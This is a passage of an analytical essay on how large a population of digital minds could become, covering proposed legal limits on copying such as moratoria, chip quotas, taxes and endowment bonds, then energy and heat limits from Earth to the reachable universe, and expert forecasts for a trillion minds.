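A government could forbid creating uploads, or allow uploads but forbid copying them. Hanson thought that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would develop uploads anyway, so a ban would only delay them. Even a world government might miss people who secretly made copies and hid them with encryption.

A temporary ban could also make the eventual increase more sudden. If a five-year ban on copying didn't restrict chip production, and computing power grew 1.8-fold a year, owners would have 19 times as much computing power when the ban ended. Hanson thought a delay would also increase inequality, because cheaper and faster hardware would give the first few uploads a bigger advantage over later ones.

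Even so, experts slightly favour waiting. Caviola and Saad asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, and 65 people answered. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the median answer was 5, the mean was 5.1 and the most common answer was 6. Only eight people thought it would be bad. The sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds important. Caviola and Saad also told respondents to ignore whether anyone could enforce the moratorium, which was Hanson's main doubt.

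Supporters of a temporary ban wanted more time to understand consciousness and build suitable institutions. They thought waiting would do little harm, because AI without experiences could keep improving in the meantime. Opponents, like Hanson, feared a sudden increase once the ban ended, and worried that research would move underground or to countries that hadn't joined. Some also thought the ban might become permanent.

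Because the survey counted only minds with experiences, such a moratorium would still let companies run any number of copies of a model that regulators believed had no experiences. Its effect on the number of running copies would therefore depend on whether regulators thought today's kind of AI had them.

### Quotas

Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They expect human societies would restrict its use, perhaps with a fixed quota of reproductive permits, and think similar rules could be acceptable for digital minds.

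A quota on minds would need an official definition of one mind, and owners could get around it by running fewer copies at higher speed. Chips are easier to count, and the most detailed proposal limits those instead. That proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes what it thinks governments should do. In its "Plan A", the United States, China and other countries let production of robots and computing power grow at most fourfold a year and require companies to buy permits. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips.

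This quota would allow five billion H100 equivalents, about 90 times what the world had at the end of 2026. At 15 digital workers per H100, that is enough to run 75 billion workers. The world's computing power grows about 2.6-fold a year, so a fourfold limit would make a difference only if automated factories or something else sped up production. In the scenario, production has sped up, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

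The LessWrong reviewer expects the robot quota to be the hardest part to negotiate. The United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has, while a limit per person would reduce China's lead. The countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

The number of copies can grow even if chips are limited. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) argues for tradable limits on AI computing, partly because they would reward efficiency. But a company that needs less computing per copy can run more copies with the same permits.

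### Taxes on copies

Hanson thought that if voters demanded action, politicians should tax uploads and copies instead of banning them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but still faster than in a world without uploads.

How far a tax reduces the number of copies depends on the elasticity of demand. If it is 2, a 1% higher price reduces the number of copies that customers want by about 2%. Suppose a digital worker costs $650 a year to run, competition keeps the price at that level, and the government adds a charge of another $650. If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, then

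*copies with the tax ÷ copies without it = (1 + tax ÷ running cost)^(−ε) = 2^(−ε)*

The last column of the table assumes that the number of copies would otherwise grow 3.4-fold a year.

| Elasticity of demand | Copies left after the tax | Delay in reaching any given number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 3 months |
| 1 | 50% | 7 months |
| 2 | 25% | 14 months |
| 3 | 12.5% | 20 months |

An elasticity of 2 matches the earlier assumption that a 1% increase in copies lowers their wage by 0.5%. Even at that elasticity, growth makes up for the tax in little more than a year if the tax falls along with running cost. A charge that stays at $650 is much more restrictive. A copy would cost more than $650 however cheap hardware became, so the number of copies could never exceed its pre-tax level unless demand grew.

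These figures apply when there is enough hardware to meet demand. When chips are scarce, their owners pay most of the tax. In October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour and cost about $1.10 an hour to own and run, before interest and staff. A tax of $1.10 an hour would have left the owner with $1.64. That would have been enough to keep the chip running, and enough to make buying more chips worthwhile unless the owner had to borrow at a high interest rate. So the tax would have raised money without removing many copies.

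Unlike a tax on computing power, a charge per copy would encourage owners to run fewer, faster copies. Growiec and colleagues also consider taxes on tokens, but expect these to matter less in the long run, as income shifts from AI software to the scarce hardware it runs on. They warn that without international cooperation, owners could avoid such taxes by moving their capital abroad.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that American politicians are already discussing AI taxes, but mainly to raise money. Senator Mark Kelly, for example, has proposed a fund that would use contributions from technology companies to support workers and infrastructure.

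Hanson acknowledged that if uploads had to pay the tax themselves, poor copies would be giving money to relatively rich humans. He advised against especially heavy taxes because he thought uploads would be less likely to revolt if they were well integrated into society.

### An endowment for each new mind

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that anyone who creates a mind might first have to post a bond large enough to meet its needs. This would protect welfare systems from rapid copying. Suppose a country spends $3 trillion a year on a basic income, which gives 300 million people $10,000 each. If a million digital minds had an equal claim and their number doubled every year, the payment would fall to about $2,300 after ten years and $91 after fifteen.

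The bond might not have to be large. At 5% interest, $13,000 would cover running costs of $650 a year forever. If running costs halve every two years, about $1,600 would be enough.

The rule would affect short-lived copies most. An hour of a digital worker's time costs about 7 cents, but anyone who started a copy for an hour's work would have to set aside $1,600 for its future. If the creator could then delete the copy and get the money back, the bond would discourage very little copying. The rule therefore works only if the copy has a right to keep running, or at least to keep the money.

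A law requiring each copy to start with an endowment large enough to live on would also make it harder for uploads to multiply on credit. In Hanson's example, a lawyer's copy starts $100,000 in debt for its hardware. Under such a law, the original or an investor would have to take on that debt instead.

Some creators might make copies to gain votes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest making a creator share one vote with all its copies, so that nobody could win an election by copying themselves. In a later paper, they add that governments could limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if those copies had the same moral status as other minds.

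### Families that limit their own numbers

If only one family of copies has a skill, that family can keep its wages high by limiting its numbers. With an elasticity of 2, it would run a quarter as many copies as competing owners would. This is the same reduction as in the tax example, but the family keeps the money that would have gone to tax.

Competition quickly weakens this restraint. If *n* equal families have the skill, and each chooses its own number while taking the others' numbers as given, then

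*wage ÷ running cost = 1 ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ (n × ε))*

With two families, the wage is 33% above running cost and there are 56% as many copies as under full competition. With ten, the wage is only 5% above running cost and there are 90% as many copies. The families could agree to act as one, but each would gain by secretly making a few more copies.

High wages would also attract newcomers. Hanson expected that whenever the wage for a skill was high enough to repay the training, uploads without the skill would make copies to learn it. A family can also lose control over its copying through a single theft. Hanson warned that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illegal copies working as slaves.

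### Whether a place that allows copying would outgrow the rest

An objection to all of these limits is that whoever refuses to adopt them will grow faster. A firm that limits its copies can lose customers to its rivals within months. A law that covers every firm in a country solves that problem, but the country may then fall behind others. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of two economies that start out equal, one growing 150% a year and the other 100%. After ten years, the first is about nine times as large as the second.

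A small country that started with 1% of the world's output and had the same advantage in growth would need much longer, about 21 years, to match everyone else combined. It would also need a steady supply of chips, which no country can make alone without a large loss of output.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which is about the country that leads in AI, tentatively concludes that a country or trading bloc with more than half of the world's output could outgrow the rest, but only if it worked hard to stop others from copying its technology. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that even a small nation could do it with a big enough head start, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Large countries that had agreed to limit the copying of digital minds could impose such an embargo, so the objection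 is much stronger against an agreement that leaves out the United States or China than against one that leaves out a small country.

Supporters of limits reply that governments can control the hardware, because so few companies design or make AI chips. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, most of them because they are in huge data centres and the others through sales records. Equipment to monitor what the chips are doing would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

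The missing 1.5% would have equalled about 825,000 H100s at the end of 2026, enough for 12 million digital workers. Owners of the missing chips would struggle to get more while inspectors watched the factories, so their share of the world's copies would shrink. But ordinary computers keep improving, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says governments might eventually have to limit or redesign consumer chips as well.

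Plan A is mainly meant to stop anyone from secretly training dangerous new models, which takes far more hardware than running a few copies of an existing one. Its inspections could also limit the world's total number of copies fairly well, but would miss many small groups of illegal copies. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to monitor privately owned computers to find those. They suggest a digital inspector that could examine everything on a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories.

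Political agreement may be harder to get than inspection technology. Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it or something similar at only 5% to 20%. It also calls for each side to be able to destroy the other's newer chips if the deal breaks down. Destroying those chips would end every copy running on them.

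## The most minds that Earth, the solar system and the reachable universe could run

If neither governments nor owners limited copying, physics eventually would. Every running copy uses energy, so the most minds that a planet, star or galaxy could run at once is

*number of minds = available power ÷ power per mind*

Power per mind is the number of operations the mind needs each second, multiplied by the energy each operation takes. The human brain uses 20 watts, which is a convenient benchmark but not a physical minimum.

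### The least energy an operation can use

Ordinary computers constantly discard information. An AND gate, one of the basic circuits in a chip, outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that a chip that keeps only the 0 cannot recover the inputs, because three different input pairs produce a 0.

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that such losses have a minimum cost. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the computer's entropy (roughly, its disorder). Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they do so by absorbing heat. The least heat per erased bit is

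*E = k × T × ln 2*

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Chips use far more energy than this. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient conventional chips could become. A transistor that stored a bit with only Landauer's minimum would often flip at random, so a reliable one needs 10 to 100 times as much energy. A 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and the chip must also charge the wires that carry the data. The paper's best estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. Each operation would still use about 74,000 times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

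| Operations per second per mind | H100 chips | Best possible conventional chips | Landauer's limit, one erased bit per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 700 watts | 0.2 watts | 3 microwatts |
| 10¹⁸ | 700 kilowatts | 210 watts | 3 milliwatts |
| 10²² | 7 gigawatts | 2 megawatts | 29 watts |

Better chips account for a factor of about 200 in the difference between the first two columns of power figures. The rest comes from switching from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, which may be too coarse for an emulation. If AI chips keep getting 40% more energy-efficient each year, they will reach the conventional ceiling around 2039.

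### Computers that don't erase

A reversible computer can get below Landauer's limit by keeping the information that a computer would normally erase. It stores every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and runs its steps backwards until its memory is as it was at the start. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that even such a computer must erase some bits, because it needs blank memory for new results and has to correct errors.

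The London company Vaire Computing has built a reversible test chip called Ice River. Its voltages rise and fall gradually, so some of the energy flows back to the power supply for reuse. In August 2025 it used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The gradual changes also slow the chip, so an owner would need more chips to do the same work in the same time. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's early chips as proofs of concept, not commercial products.

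A 30% saving is small compared with the efficiency ordinary chips could still gain, but reversible computing could matter much more in the long run because it has no known minimum energy per operation. If a mind erased only one bit for every million operations, the figures in the last column of the table could in principle shrink a millionfold. The number of minds would then depend far more on how much matter each one needed than on power.

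### How much heat Earth can take

A computer turns all the electricity it uses into heat, and nearly all other uses of energy end the same way. If people and machines use a total power of *P* watts, the average heat added to each square metre of Earth's surface is

*added heat = P ÷ (5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres)*

The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts), or 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compares this with the 2.7 watts per square metre added by greenhouse gases from human activity. Waste heat is a negligible cause of global warming today, but it would match the greenhouse contribution if energy use grew 70-fold.

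A warmer surface radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Balbi and Lingam's simple model of this balance gives

*warming = 288 × [(1 + added heat ÷ 238)^¼ − 1]*

where 288 kelvins is Earth's average surface temperature and 238 watts per square metre is the sunlight it absorbs. The table applies the formula to their two danger thresholds and to a warming of one degree.

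| Warming from waste heat | Added heat per square metre | Total power | Minds at 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 3.3 watts | 1,700 terawatts | 85 trillion |
| 6 °C, possibly enough for ecosystems to collapse worldwide | 20 watts | 10,000 terawatts | 520 trillion |
| 42 °C, when Earth starts losing its water | 170 watts | 88,000 terawatts | 4,400 trillion |

These population estimates are probably too high. Balbi and Lingam checked the formula against climate simulations of industrial regions, which showed 20% to 50% more warming than the formula predicts. The table also assumes that all the power reaches the minds, but power plants commonly lose half or more of their fuel's energy as heat. Losses that large would at least halve every number in the last column.

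Solar power adds less heat, because Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Earth reflects about 30% of the light it receives, so a perfectly black and perfectly efficient panel would add only about 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it supplied. A more realistic black panel, with 20% efficiency, has to absorb five watts of sunlight to supply one watt of electricity, so it adds about 1.5 watts of heat, compared with two for a fuel-burning plant with 50% efficiency. Panels over dark ocean would add less heat, because water reflects little light.

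Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimated that Earth could run 140 trillion digital minds on 1% of its sunlight. The calculation uses 12 watts per mind, but the text gives 20 watts, which would reduce the estimate to about 87 trillion. Producing that much power from fuel would warm the planet by about one degree.

The heat limit mainly protects people and other living things. Chips work at up to about 100 °C, so a population of digital minds that didn't care about the biosphere could warm the Earth by much more than the six degrees in the table.

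### Capturing the Sun's output

In space, computers can radiate their heat away without warming a planet. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, enough to run 1.9 × 10²⁵ minds at 20 watts each, or about two million billion for every human now alive.

To use all of this power, builders would have to surround the Sun with collectors. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed this in 1960, and the structure is usually called a Dyson sphere. A solid shell would be unstable, so most designs are swarms of separate satellites.

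Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how long it would take to turn Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. They use a tenth of their energy to throw material into space, where other machines turn it into more collectors, which beam power back to Mercury. If each batch takes five years to process and the collectors deliver a third of the energy they receive, the machines take the whole planet apart in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four. Half of Mercury would be enough to surround the Sun, at Mercury's distance, with a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

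The 31 years cover only the collectors, which are mostly thin mirrors. Computers would be much harder to make. If the other half of Mercury became computers for 1.9 × 10²⁵ minds, each mind would get less than 9 grams. If each computer instead weighed as much as a human brain, about 1.4 kilograms, the full population would need more than four times the mass of Earth. Half of Mercury would then be enough for less than 1% of the minds that the Sun could power, so matter would limit the population more than energy would.

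Storing an emulation would take little mass. Armstrong and Sandberg note that DNA holds about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, so an emulation's 1 to 3 petabytes would weigh 9 to 26 micrograms at that density. But nobody knows how to run a mind at anything like that density.

Heat also limits how close to the Sun the computers can be. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) shows that the temperature of a complete sphere is inversely proportional to the square root of its distance from the Sun. At Mercury's distance it would be about 360 °C, far too hot for ordinary chips. To stay below 100 °C, the sphere would have to be slightly farther out than Earth. A shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance would take roughly an Earth's mass of material.

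Wright also works out the most bits a sphere could erase each second:

*erasures per second = (4 ÷ 3) × L ÷ (k × T × ln 2) × (1 − T ÷ T☉)*

*L* is the Sun's output, *T* is the sphere's temperature and *T☉* is the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,770 kelvins. The last factor is the share of sunlight that an ideal engine could turn into useful work. The 4/3 appears because radiation carries away a third more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing into a cooler object.

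At Earth's distance from the Sun, the formula gives about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second and erases one bit in each, that is enough for 10³² minds, several million times as many as if each mind used 20 watts. But one Earth's mass of material, divided among that many minds, would give each only about 50 micrograms.

A colder sphere can erase more bits with the same energy, so Wright's earlier *Dyson Spheres* (2020) suggested that computing might favour large, cold spheres, though with strongly diminishing returns. The later paper concludes that small, hot ones usually make better use of material. To double the erasure rate of a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun, the sphere would have to be nearly four times as far out, with about 14 times the area. Wright also finds little or no benefit in a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested spheres, each running on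 the waste heat of the one inside it.

### Why exponential growth has to end

Suppose the power that minds and their industries use doubles every year, starting from today's 20 terawatts. It reaches the Sun's whole output when

*2ⁿ = 3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹³) = 1.9 × 10¹³*

which happens after about 44 years. The result depends only weakly on the starting point, since a tenfold error changes it by just over three years.

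| Power use doubles every | Waste heat warms Earth by 6 °C after | Power use equals the Sun's output after |
|---|---|---|
| 41 years (1.7% a year, as in 2025) | 370 years | 1,800 years |
| 14 months (an automated industry) | 11 years | 51 years |
| 12 months | 9 years | 44 years |
| 1 month | 9 months | 3.7 years |

Even slow exponential growth therefore reaches these limits soon by historical standards. Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grows 1% a year, an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of when the growth starts.

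The number of minds could keep growing after the power supply stopped growing if each mind used less energy. But cutting each mind's power from 20 watts to the 3 microwatts in the first table would allow only 23 more doublings. Reversible computers might allow some more, until there was no matter left to build them.

Other stars can't keep exponential growth going either. If power use kept doubling every year after reaching the Sun's output, it would need all 250 billion stars in the Milky Way within 38 years. Only several hundred stars are within 38 light years, the farthest that even light could travel in that time.

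If settlers spread in every direction at a steady speed *v*, the region they have reached after *t* years has a volume of

*(4 ÷ 3) × π × (v × t)³*

The number of available stars, and of minds they can power, therefore grows at most with the cube of time. After *t* years of expansion, the yearly rate of cubic growth is 3 ÷ *t*, whatever the speed of expansion. It is 3% after 100 years, 1% after 300 years and 0.0003% after a million. Inside the Milky Way, growth would slow further once the settled region was wider than the thickness of the galaxy's disc, because it could then expand in only two dimensions.

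Copying could easily outpace growth of 1% a year. By Hanson's growth-rate rule, income per mind would then fall towards subsistence unless something other than hardware limited the population.

### The reachable universe

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The estimate assumes 10¹³ stars, each powering computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and 10¹⁷ operations a second per human mind. That gives 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives.

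The figure of 10⁴² operations came from an unpublished manuscript on Matrioshka brains, but it has held up reasonably well. For a star like the Sun, it implies 38 watts per mind, close to the power a brain uses, and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, roughly twice the energy Ho and colleagues expect the best conventional chips to need. For readers who doubt that software can be a person, Bostrom adds a more cautious figure of 10²³ biological humans, or 10¹⁰ around each star.

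Bostrom used these numbers to make an ethical argument. He concludes that if it is good to create happy lives, safety matters far more than speed, even though a delay means that vast numbers of lives are never lived, because galaxies last for billions of years. By his estimate, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of never settling them is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Anyone who cares only about people who will exist anyway has more reason to want speed, since those people might otherwise die before they could benefit.

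Galaxies beyond the supercluster are harder to reach because space is expanding, and the most distant ones recede too fast for any spacecraft to catch. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how many galaxies small self-copying machines launched from our solar system could reach.

| Launch speed | Way of slowing down on arrival | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 116 million |
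| 80% of light speed | Nuclear fusion | 762 million |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 4.1 billion |

Each machine would weigh 30 grams without its rocket. On arrival it would build copies of itself from local material, and these would spread to the galaxy's other stars. Launching at least two machines to every galaxy, to allow for collisions with dust, would take no more than six hours of the Sun's energy output. If each machine weighed 500 tons, like a design from 1980, the launches could take up to 11,400 years of that output. That is still brief compared with the journey, so the estimate of how far settlers could get depends much more on whether anyone can build a machine that still works after billions of years.

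Newberry calculated capacities for several regions, assuming 20 watts per mind and that only 1% of the available power goes to digital minds.

| Region | Minds at once | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Solar system | 10²³ | Newberry, 1% of the Sun's output |
| Solar system | 2 × 10²⁵ | All of the Sun's output, 20 watts per mind |
| Milky Way | 10³⁴ | Newberry, 1% of starlight |
| Virgo Supercluster | 10³⁸ | Bostrom, 10²⁵ minds per star |
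| Reachable universe | 10⁴⁴ | Newberry, 1% of starlight from 8 billion galaxies |

Newberry treats all stars as Sun-like, but most are much dimmer, so the totals for whole galaxies are probably several times too high. The assumption that minds use only 1% of the power is arbitrary and could easily make the totals too low by an even larger factor.

The last row is also misleading if read as the number of minds running at once, because settlers would need many billions of years to reach the farthest galaxies, and stars like the Sun would have burned out at home by then. The figure makes more sense as a step towards the total number of lives. Newberry multiplies it by 10¹⁰ centuries, or a trillion years, and gets 10⁵⁴ lives. A later estimate by Bostrom, which Newberry cites, is at least 10⁵⁸.

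### Whether to wait for a colder universe

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so the same energy can erase more bits when the surroundings are colder. Radiation left over from the early universe keeps empty space at about 3 kelvins today. As space expands, the temperature will fall to around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins in 1.4 trillion years, when each joule could erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. Sandberg and colleagues therefore argue that a civilization that wants to do as much computing as possible should gather resources now and use them much later. They suggest that aliens could be dormant until the universe cools, which might explain why astronomers see no sign of them.

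Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilization can erase bits now without giving up anything later. They argue that the entropy from erased bits can go into other matter, and that it is a mistake to assume it has to go into the radiation that fills space. If a civilization has one hot object and one cold one, an engine between them can power the erasing and move the entropy into the colder object until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two objects are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of space.

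By this argument, waiting helps only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference. Until then, it has good reason to expand. Bennett and colleagues find a gap in the original argument, but their own model is also simple. They say that a more realistic treatment of the expanding universe might change the conclusion about what happens once everything is used up.

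Sandberg and colleagues also assume that a civilization can solve its internal coordination problems, which would be difficult for a population of copyable minds. A group that refused to wait could use the stored energy to run more copies of itself, and the others would have to keep preventing this until the wait ended.

Waiting would also mean far fewer minds at any one time. In one of Sandberg and colleagues' examples, a civilization the size of a supercluster runs at a hundred-millionth of a kelvin on about 10¹⁰ watts, the output of a large power plant, and could erase 10⁴¹ bits a second. If each mind needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, as Bostrom assumes, and each operation erases one bit, the civilization could run 10²⁴ minds at human speed. Bostrom's figure for a supercluster that uses its starlight as it is emitted is 10³⁸. The smaller population could still live more lives in total. If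 stars keep shining for about 10 trillion years and a life lasts a century, the larger population lives at most about 10⁴⁹ lives, and the smaller one would pass that total after about 10²⁷ years. The smaller population's energy would last for more than 10⁴⁴ years, although the protons in its hardware might decay long before then.

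## What it would take to reach a trillion minds

A trillion digital minds would be about 120 for every human now alive. The Sun could power far more than that, so physics doesn't rule out such a population. In a 2025 survey, Caviola and Saad asked experts how soon there might be a trillion humans' worth of digital minds, the highest threshold in the survey.

### What the experts forecast

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They recruited 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no particular expertise. To count as a digital mind in this survey, a system had to be capable of subjective experience and have at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

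Participants estimated how many years after the first digital mind all digital minds together would have the same capacity for welfare as a given number of humans. The last column covers the quarter of participants who best predicted their colleagues' answers to two other questions.

| Humans matched | Median (years) | Mean (years) | Median of the best predictors (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 12.9 | 0 |
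| 1 million | 2 | 33.2 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 89.2 | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 497.6 | 9 |

The means are much larger than the medians because a few people expected growth to take hundreds or thousands of years. In a group of 50, a single answer of 10,000 years raises the mean by about 200 years. Some participants answered "never". Caviola and Saad counted those answers as 10,000 years in the medians and left them out of the means.

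If the medians are read as a single forecast, growth starts very fast and then slows. Welfare capacity doubles about every five weeks between the first and second years, but only every six months between the fifth and tenth. That later pace, about fourfold a year, is not much faster than the recent growth in capacity to run AI models. Participants attributed the fast start mainly to existing hardware, since a company that can make one digital mind could use its training chips to run many more.

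Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, although the median participant gave only a 40% chance of any digital mind by then. The ten-year figure depends on that assumption, so it is not a forecast that a trillion minds will exist by some date. One participant noted that the assumption makes fast growth more likely, because a mind that arrives so early is probably easy to make.

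The sample may also lean towards people who expect fast growth. Most participants had some connection to effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), LessWrong or AI safety, where people tend to take digital minds seriously. The participants who best predicted their colleagues' answers expected even faster growth, but this could be chance, because Caviola and Saad tested many correlations. Predicting those answers well may also only require knowing who was likely to take part.

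Shiller, who counts digital minds by outward traits instead of experience, expects between millions and tens of billions of them by 2050. Fewer than a trillion minds could match the welfare capacity of a trillion humans if some had far more capacity than a person. Most participants doubted that such minds would contribute much in the first ten years.

### A trillion minds with a brain's worth of computing

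According to one argument in the survey responses, there may well be enough "effective compute" for a trillion minds when the first digital mind exists. A common estimate is that a human brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a trillion minds would need 10²⁷ FLOP/s. If effective compute grew at the combined rate of a 4.6-fold yearly increase in the compute used to train AI and a threefold yearly improvement in software, it would rise from what the world's chips provided at the end of 2025 to enough for a trillion minds in about four years.

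Projections based on the growth of training compute are too optimistic because the world's total compute grows more slowly. Counting software improvements as extra hardware also assumes that each mind will soon need far less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Without software improvements, hardware growth of 2.6-fold a year would take about 11 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP/s, enough to run a trillion minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

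An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a trillion minds would need about a trillion H100s, or half as many in 8-bit arithmetic. At 700 watts each, a trillion chips would draw 7 × 10¹⁴ watts, a little over 200 times the world's average electricity use. They would release 1.4 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, enough to warm the planet by about 0.4 °C, using the previous section's formula.

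Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that a data centre typically draws about twice its chips' rated power. With that overhead, the heat would be about 2.7 watts per square metre, comparable to the net warming effect of all human activity so far. The electricity use would be about 30,000 times that of all data centres in 2024, which Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* puts at 415 terawatt-hours.

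Better hardware could remove most of this problem. If each mind used 20 watts, like a brain, a trillion minds would need about as much energy as humanity uses now. The best possible conventional chips would use 0.2 watts per mind, so the chips for a trillion minds would need only about 7% of the world's present electricity.

None of this applies to detailed brain emulations, because they also need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory each. Holding one petabyte takes 12,500 H100s. A trillion emulations on H100s would draw more than 100 times as much power as Earth absorbs from the Sun, so they would need a very different kind of memory or have to run in space.

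### A trillion minds thinking in text

The other route is to count a language model as one mind if it produces text as fast as a person thinks, about 8 tokens a second. A trillion such minds would produce about 8 × 10¹² tokens a second.

That is 400 times what Epoch AI estimates the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have generated at the end of 2025 if all requests were short, and up to 17,000 times if all were very long. If capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, it would reach that level in 5 to 8 years, between late 2030 and late 2033. At 2.5-fold a year it would take 7 to 11 years, and at 1.8-fold it would take 10 to 17.

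The evidence on whether the faster rate can last is mixed. Epoch AI sees signs that sales of new computing capacity have been growing more slowly, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports much faster growth at one supplier, Broadcom, whose shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in total computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

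The money required is a stronger reason for doubt. Epoch AI expected AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If compute per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, compute can keep growing 3.4-fold a year only if spending grows about 2.4-fold a year. After five years of that growth, annual AI spending would equal about 80% of today's world output. The economy would have to grow enormously, or each unit of compute would have to support many more copies.

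### Why the two answers differ

The GB200 and GB300 chips made up about 40% of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Running a trillion text-based minds would take an estimated 400 to 17,000 times as much compute as those chips provide, or 3.3 billion to 133 billion H100 equivalents. The brain-based method gives an estimate of a trillion H100 equivalents, about 7 to 300 times as many.

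Most of the gap comes from differences in how much arithmetic a mind is assumed to need under each method. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At the speed of human thought, that is about 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, 200 to 1,200 times less than the 10¹⁵ usually assumed for a brain. Much of this advantage disappears in practice, because chips run below their rated speed and have to process long texts as well as generate new ones.

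The brain-based estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is meant to cover seeing, moving a body and forming new memories as well as thinking in words, whereas the token method covers only the words. The token method better estimates how many copies of today's models could run, but it may badly underestimate the hardware needed for minds that perceive and learn as people do.

It is also unclear whether a stream of text at human speed would count as a mind in Caviola and Saad's sense. One participant found it plausible that today's leading models already have experiences, spread in small amounts across a huge number of brief moments. If so, much of the welfare capacity might already exist, but not in a form most people would recognize as individuals.

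A trillion digital workers would need more hardware than a trillion thinkers. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, which is 3 to 33 times as many as a person's thoughts would take in that time. At 3.4-fold annual growth, reaching a trillion workers would therefore take one to three years longer than reaching a trillion thinkers.

### Who could pay for them

By the earlier estimate, an H100's worth of computing costs about $1.10 an hour, or $9,600 a year. One mind would then cost about $32 a year if it handled short conversations, $1,300 if it worked on long tasks and $9,600 if it needed a brain's worth of computing. Market prices are in the same range. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, so a mind writing nonstop at thinking speed would cost about $1,050 a year.

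World output is a little over $100 trillion a year. At today's prices, a trillion minds would cost about 30% of that in the cheapest case, 12 times world output for long tasks, and 90 times world output for brain-level computing. Costs would have to fall a long way to make the last two cases affordable.

People who want company couldn't use a trillion minds, however cheap, because humans have only enough attention to keep about 5 billion busy at an average moment. Employers could use more, as long as each extra copy earned at least as much as it cost. Some survey participants thought that people might create large numbers of happy minds for moral reasons, but those minds would depend on donors unless they earned enough to support themselves.

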